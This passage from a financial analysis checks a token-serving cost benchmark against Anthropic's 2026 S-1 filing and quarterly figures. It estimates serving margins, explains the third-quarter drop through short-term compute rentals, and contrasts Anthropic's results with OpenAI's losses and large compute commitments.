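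Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's revenue in 2025 exceeded its inference costs by $1.8 billion, but that training cost $4.1 billion. At the same margin, Anthropic would have needed 2.3 times as much revenue to cover inference and training, before paying its staff, and more if its next models cost more to train.

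## Do the labs' own accounts agree with the benchmark?

Anthropic's accounts support the benchmark's main result, that API tokens sell on average for more than they cost to serve, but they suggest lower margins than the benchmark predicts. The public figures for OpenAI are insufficient for the same comparison.

The main evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. A week later it added unaudited third-quarter results, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

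Anthropic reports its spending on compute and infrastructure as a single amount. The table compares this amount with revenue, using figures from Sacra's *Anthropic*, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Parekh, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The computing costs in the first three rows follow from these sources' ratios and half-year totals.

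| Quarter | Revenue | Computing cost | Revenue ÷ computing | Lowest serving margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | 0.40 | – |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | about $3.0 billion | about 0.7 | – |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | 1.40 | 28% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | 2.08 | 52% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 1.72 | 42% |

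The last column assumes that Anthropic used all of this computing to serve customers:

lowest serving margin = 1 − computing cost ÷ revenue

If some of the computing spending went to research, serving cost less and the margin was higher. In 2025 the company spent more on computing than it earned, so the formula gives no useful minimum margin for that year.

### What the computing cost includes

*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figures include the training of new models, and the totals for 2025 support this. Anthropic's computing cost about $7.4 billion that year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion for inference and training combined, and far above its estimate for inference alone.

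The total includes nearly all of Anthropic's hardware costs, because the company has rented almost all its hardware instead of buying chips and spreading their cost over several years. Tully puts Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 at $482 million, about a twentieth of its computing cost.

It is less clear whether the computing total includes free use, which Anthropic lists separately among its operating expenses, according to The Information. The table's minimum margin holds for paid tokens either way, because including free use would only make them look more expensive to serve than they are. But if the total excludes free use, the margin after paying for free users could be lower than the table shows.

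A lab's reported margin also depends on how it records sales through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* expected regulators to look at closely. A lab that counts as the principal in a sale records everything the customer pays as revenue, while one that counts as the cloud company's agent records only its own share. Axios reported in October that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does, and that the figure was $20 billion lower without them. If a company spent $25 billion on computing, its margin would be 64% on the larger revenue and 50% on the smaller.

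The benchmark compares cost with the price customers pay, so revenue counted in full matches it better. The minimum margin could still be wrong if a cloud company runs Claude on its own machines and deducts the cost from the revenue it passes on to Anthropic, because Anthropic might record that deduction as a sales expense.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin gives a weaker minimum that doesn't depend on where the company records such costs. It was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It leaves out share-based pay, non-cash donations and, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), legal settlements. It counts everything else, including training, free users and payments to partners, so serving can't have cost more than 81% of revenue in the second quarter or 85% in the third.

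Anthropic's accounts also allow a separate test of whether its API prices cover its computing costs. Customers who pay by use brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. All of Anthropic's computing in those months, including research and subscribers' use, cost $18.8 billion. Subtracting that entire cost from the pay-by-use revenue still leaves 28% of the revenue. Unless cloud partners bear a large computing cost that appears elsewhere in the accounts, Anthropic can't have been selling these tokens at a loss on average, though some models or customers could still have been unprofitable.

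### Why the ratio fell in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, but its computing costs rose 78%. The company blames $5.0 billion of computing it rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts.

Suppose the short-term capacity cost 50% more. At multi-year rates, Anthropic would have paid $1.7 billion less for it, and the ratio would have been 2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter. A premium of that size is plausible, since on Ornn's figures the one-month rent for a B200 is 85% above the five-year rate. (If Anthropic also rented at short notice in the second quarter, it would take a larger premium to explain the whole fall.)

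Lower prices explain a smaller part of the drop in the minimum margin. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, the minimum margin would have been 44% instead of 42%, so they account for about two points of the ten-point drop.

The fall in margin is therefore weak evidence that Claude became harder to serve. A lab's margin can drop by ten points in three months because the lab paid more for the same GPU-hours, and a benchmark that uses last year's GPU rental prices would not reflect the increase.

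### Margins from 40% to 85%

Other published margins for Anthropic range from about 40% to 85%. Much of the difference comes from how much of the computing each one counts as the cost of serving:

serving margin = 1 − share of computing used for serving ÷ (revenue ÷ computing cost)

| Serving margin | Share of computing used for serving, Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 100% | 83% |
| 60% | 83% | 69% |
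| 70% | 62% | 52% |
| 85% | 31% | 26% |

The 40% figure comes from press reports about 2025 and matches Epoch AI's estimates for that year. It can't be right for either of these quarters, because serving would then have needed more computing than Anthropic had.

A forecast for the second quarter was only slightly higher. PitchBook (2026) concluded in June from data on computing costs that Anthropic's gross margin for the quarter was heading for about 44%. Quartz (2026) had reported in May that Anthropic expected to spend 56 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing, down from 71 cents in the first quarter, and 44% is what remains if all 56 cents count as the cost of sales. Anthropic actually spent 48 cents, so the 44% was too low even as a minimum. It was also never an estimate of the margin on serving alone.

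The 85% appears in the headline of Palazzolo's newsletter for The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The headline doesn't define the margin. It can't account for all of Anthropic's computing costs, because it would then be at most 52%. If it counts only the cost of serving customers, less than a third of the company's computing went to serving them. That is possible for a lab that trains large models, but the 85% could also cover only some products or customers. Without a definition, we can't use it to work out how much Anthropic earns on a token.

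How Anthropic divides its computing spending can be roughly estimated from its 2025 figures. Revenue was $4.6 billion and the margin was 40%, so serving cost about $2.75 billion, or 37% of total computing spending. If serving takes the same share in 2026, the serving margin would be 82% in the second quarter and 78% in the third.

Serving's share has probably risen since then, because revenue grew eightfold between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 while computing costs only slightly more than tripled. A more cautious estimate keeps Anthropic's spending on research computing at its level from the end of 2025, about $1.8 billion a quarter, and counts all other computing costs as serving. This gives margins of 67% in the second quarter and 52% in the third. Anthropic is unlikely to have cut research computing while competing to release better models, so its true margins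 were probably at least this high. Both estimates depend on the 40% figure for 2025, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

### How a company can lose money on profitable tokens

A company can earn a margin on its tokens and still make a loss, as Anthropic did in its third quarter. Its revenue exceeded its entire computing cost by $7.1 billion, but its other operating expenses were $7.7 billion, including $2.0 billion to match employees' donations, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. None of those other expenses rises much when a customer sends one more request.

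The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but it is useless as evidence about token prices because $21.9 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing. As Parekh explains, these notes become more valuable when the company does, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Over the first nine months, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

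Training is a more serious cost. More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). This supports Ed Zitron's argument that a lab has to keep training to stay in business. Anyone who accepts this can use the minimum margins of 52% and 42%, which already count research computing as a cost. On this stricter measure, Anthropic lost money throughout 2025 and has covered its computing costs in every quarter of 2026, though it also has to pay its staff out of the margin.

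OpenAI's overall position looks much worse. Zitron's reporting, which the Financial Times verified, made its audited accounts for 2025 public. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. Nearly $17 billion, close to half of the costs, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Those payments exceed OpenAI's revenue, so even if they were all for computing, they would not give a useful minimum for the serving margin. Anthropic's figures for 2025 have the same limitation.

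OpenAI's operating loss is not enough to determine its serving margin, because the same loss is consistent with different splits between serving and other costs. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so its adjusted costs were about $20.9 billion. If serving cost $4 billion of that, the serving margin was 60% and everything else cost $16.9 billion. If serving cost $11 billion, the margin was −10% and everything else cost $9.9 billion.

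Epoch AI's analysis found decent gross margins on running OpenAI's models, which favours the first case, but it is an outside estimate. OpenAI also has far more free users than Anthropic. Sacra puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion in August 2026. OpenAI's margin across all use could therefore be low even if it earns as much on each paid token as Anthropic does.

### Predicted and reported margins

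Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic was selling in the second quarter, had a blended price of $1.88 per million tokens with Wickham's mix. If a million tokens cost 25 cents to serve, as with Kimi K3, serving would take 13% of revenue, leaving a margin of 87%.

The predicted margin is even higher with SemiAnalysis' token mix for coding sessions. With that mix, customers paid 99 cents per million tokens for Opus 4.7. Scaling SemiAnalysis' measured cost for DeepSeek V4 Pro to Kimi K3's size, at 60% utilisation, gives a cost of about 3 cents, or a margin of 97%. At that margin, serving would have used only 7% of Anthropic's computing in the second quarter, which is hard to believe for a company with so many customers.

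The estimates based on Anthropic's accounts put the cost of serving at 18% to 33% of revenue in the second quarter and 22% to 48% in the third. The lower prediction, 13%, is therefore too low by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 3.6. Several modest differences can together produce a gap that large, as the next table illustrates with invented but plausible values for four of them.

| Change to the benchmark | Cost is multiplied by | Serving cost as a share of revenue |
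|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 as the stand-in, at list prices | – | 13% |
| Customers pay 20% less than list price on average | 1.25 | 17% |
| GPUs are 60% busy instead of 75% | 1.25 | 21% |
| One free token for every five sold | 1.2 | 25% |
| Claude needs 1.5 times as much GPU time as Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 37% |

Together, the four would lower the margin from 87% to 63%. The accounts can't show which matters most, because all four would have the same effect on the total.

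Higher **rent** alone could explain as much. At the $11 an hour SpaceX was charging in November, instead of Wickham's $4, serving Kimi K3 would cost 69 cents per million tokens, or 37% of the price of Opus 4.7. Anthropic is a large customer of SpaceX. Quartz reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and three months at that rate would equal 38% of Anthropic's computing cost in the third quarter.

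**Larger models** could also explain the gap, but the accounts limit how large they can be. If cost rises in proportion to active parameters, a model with a trillion would cost 28% more to serve than customers paid for Opus 4.7 with Wickham's mix of tokens. If Opus was also typical of what Anthropic sold, a serving margin of at least 52% would require models with no more than about 375 billion active parameters. A trillion would still be possible if cost rises more slowly with size, or if customers' mix of tokens is closer to the one SemiAnalysis measured.

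Anthropic's payments to cloud partners belong in the comparison only where they cover the computing itself. A sales commission reduces what Anthropic keeps but adds no GPU time, so the benchmark rightly excludes it.

Subscribers also lower the average price, since many of them use tokens worth more at list prices than their fee. The accounts put an upper limit on this effect. If serving costs 13% of list prices, Anthropic's computing over the nine months could have served tokens with a list value of about $141 billion. Customers billed by use accounted for $26.3 billion of that, so subscribers got at most 17 times what they paid, even if no computing went to research or free users. If serving costs 30% of list prices, the limit is five times. The $200 subscriber who uses $8,000 worth of tokens gets 40 times the fee, so such subscribers can't be typical.

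**Idle capacity** probably explains little of the gap so far, because a company with many spare GPUs would have had no reason to rent $5 billion worth at short notice. It could matter much more from now on, because Anthropic has commitments of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing, though 吕 notes that $213.8 billion of that still depends on conditions or can be cancelled before it takes effect. Before the amendment, Tully counted contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these commitments would reduce margins if demand slowed.

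Sacra reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the year from October 2026. Some of the money may go to equipment whose cost Anthropic can spread over several years. If all of it counted as computing cost in that year, Anthropic would need $120 billion in revenue to keep the third quarter's ratio of revenue to computing cost, which was 1.72. At the third quarter's rate, revenue would be $68 billion, which is less than the computing cost, as in 2025. That would be true even if the GPU time needed to answer a request hadn't changed.
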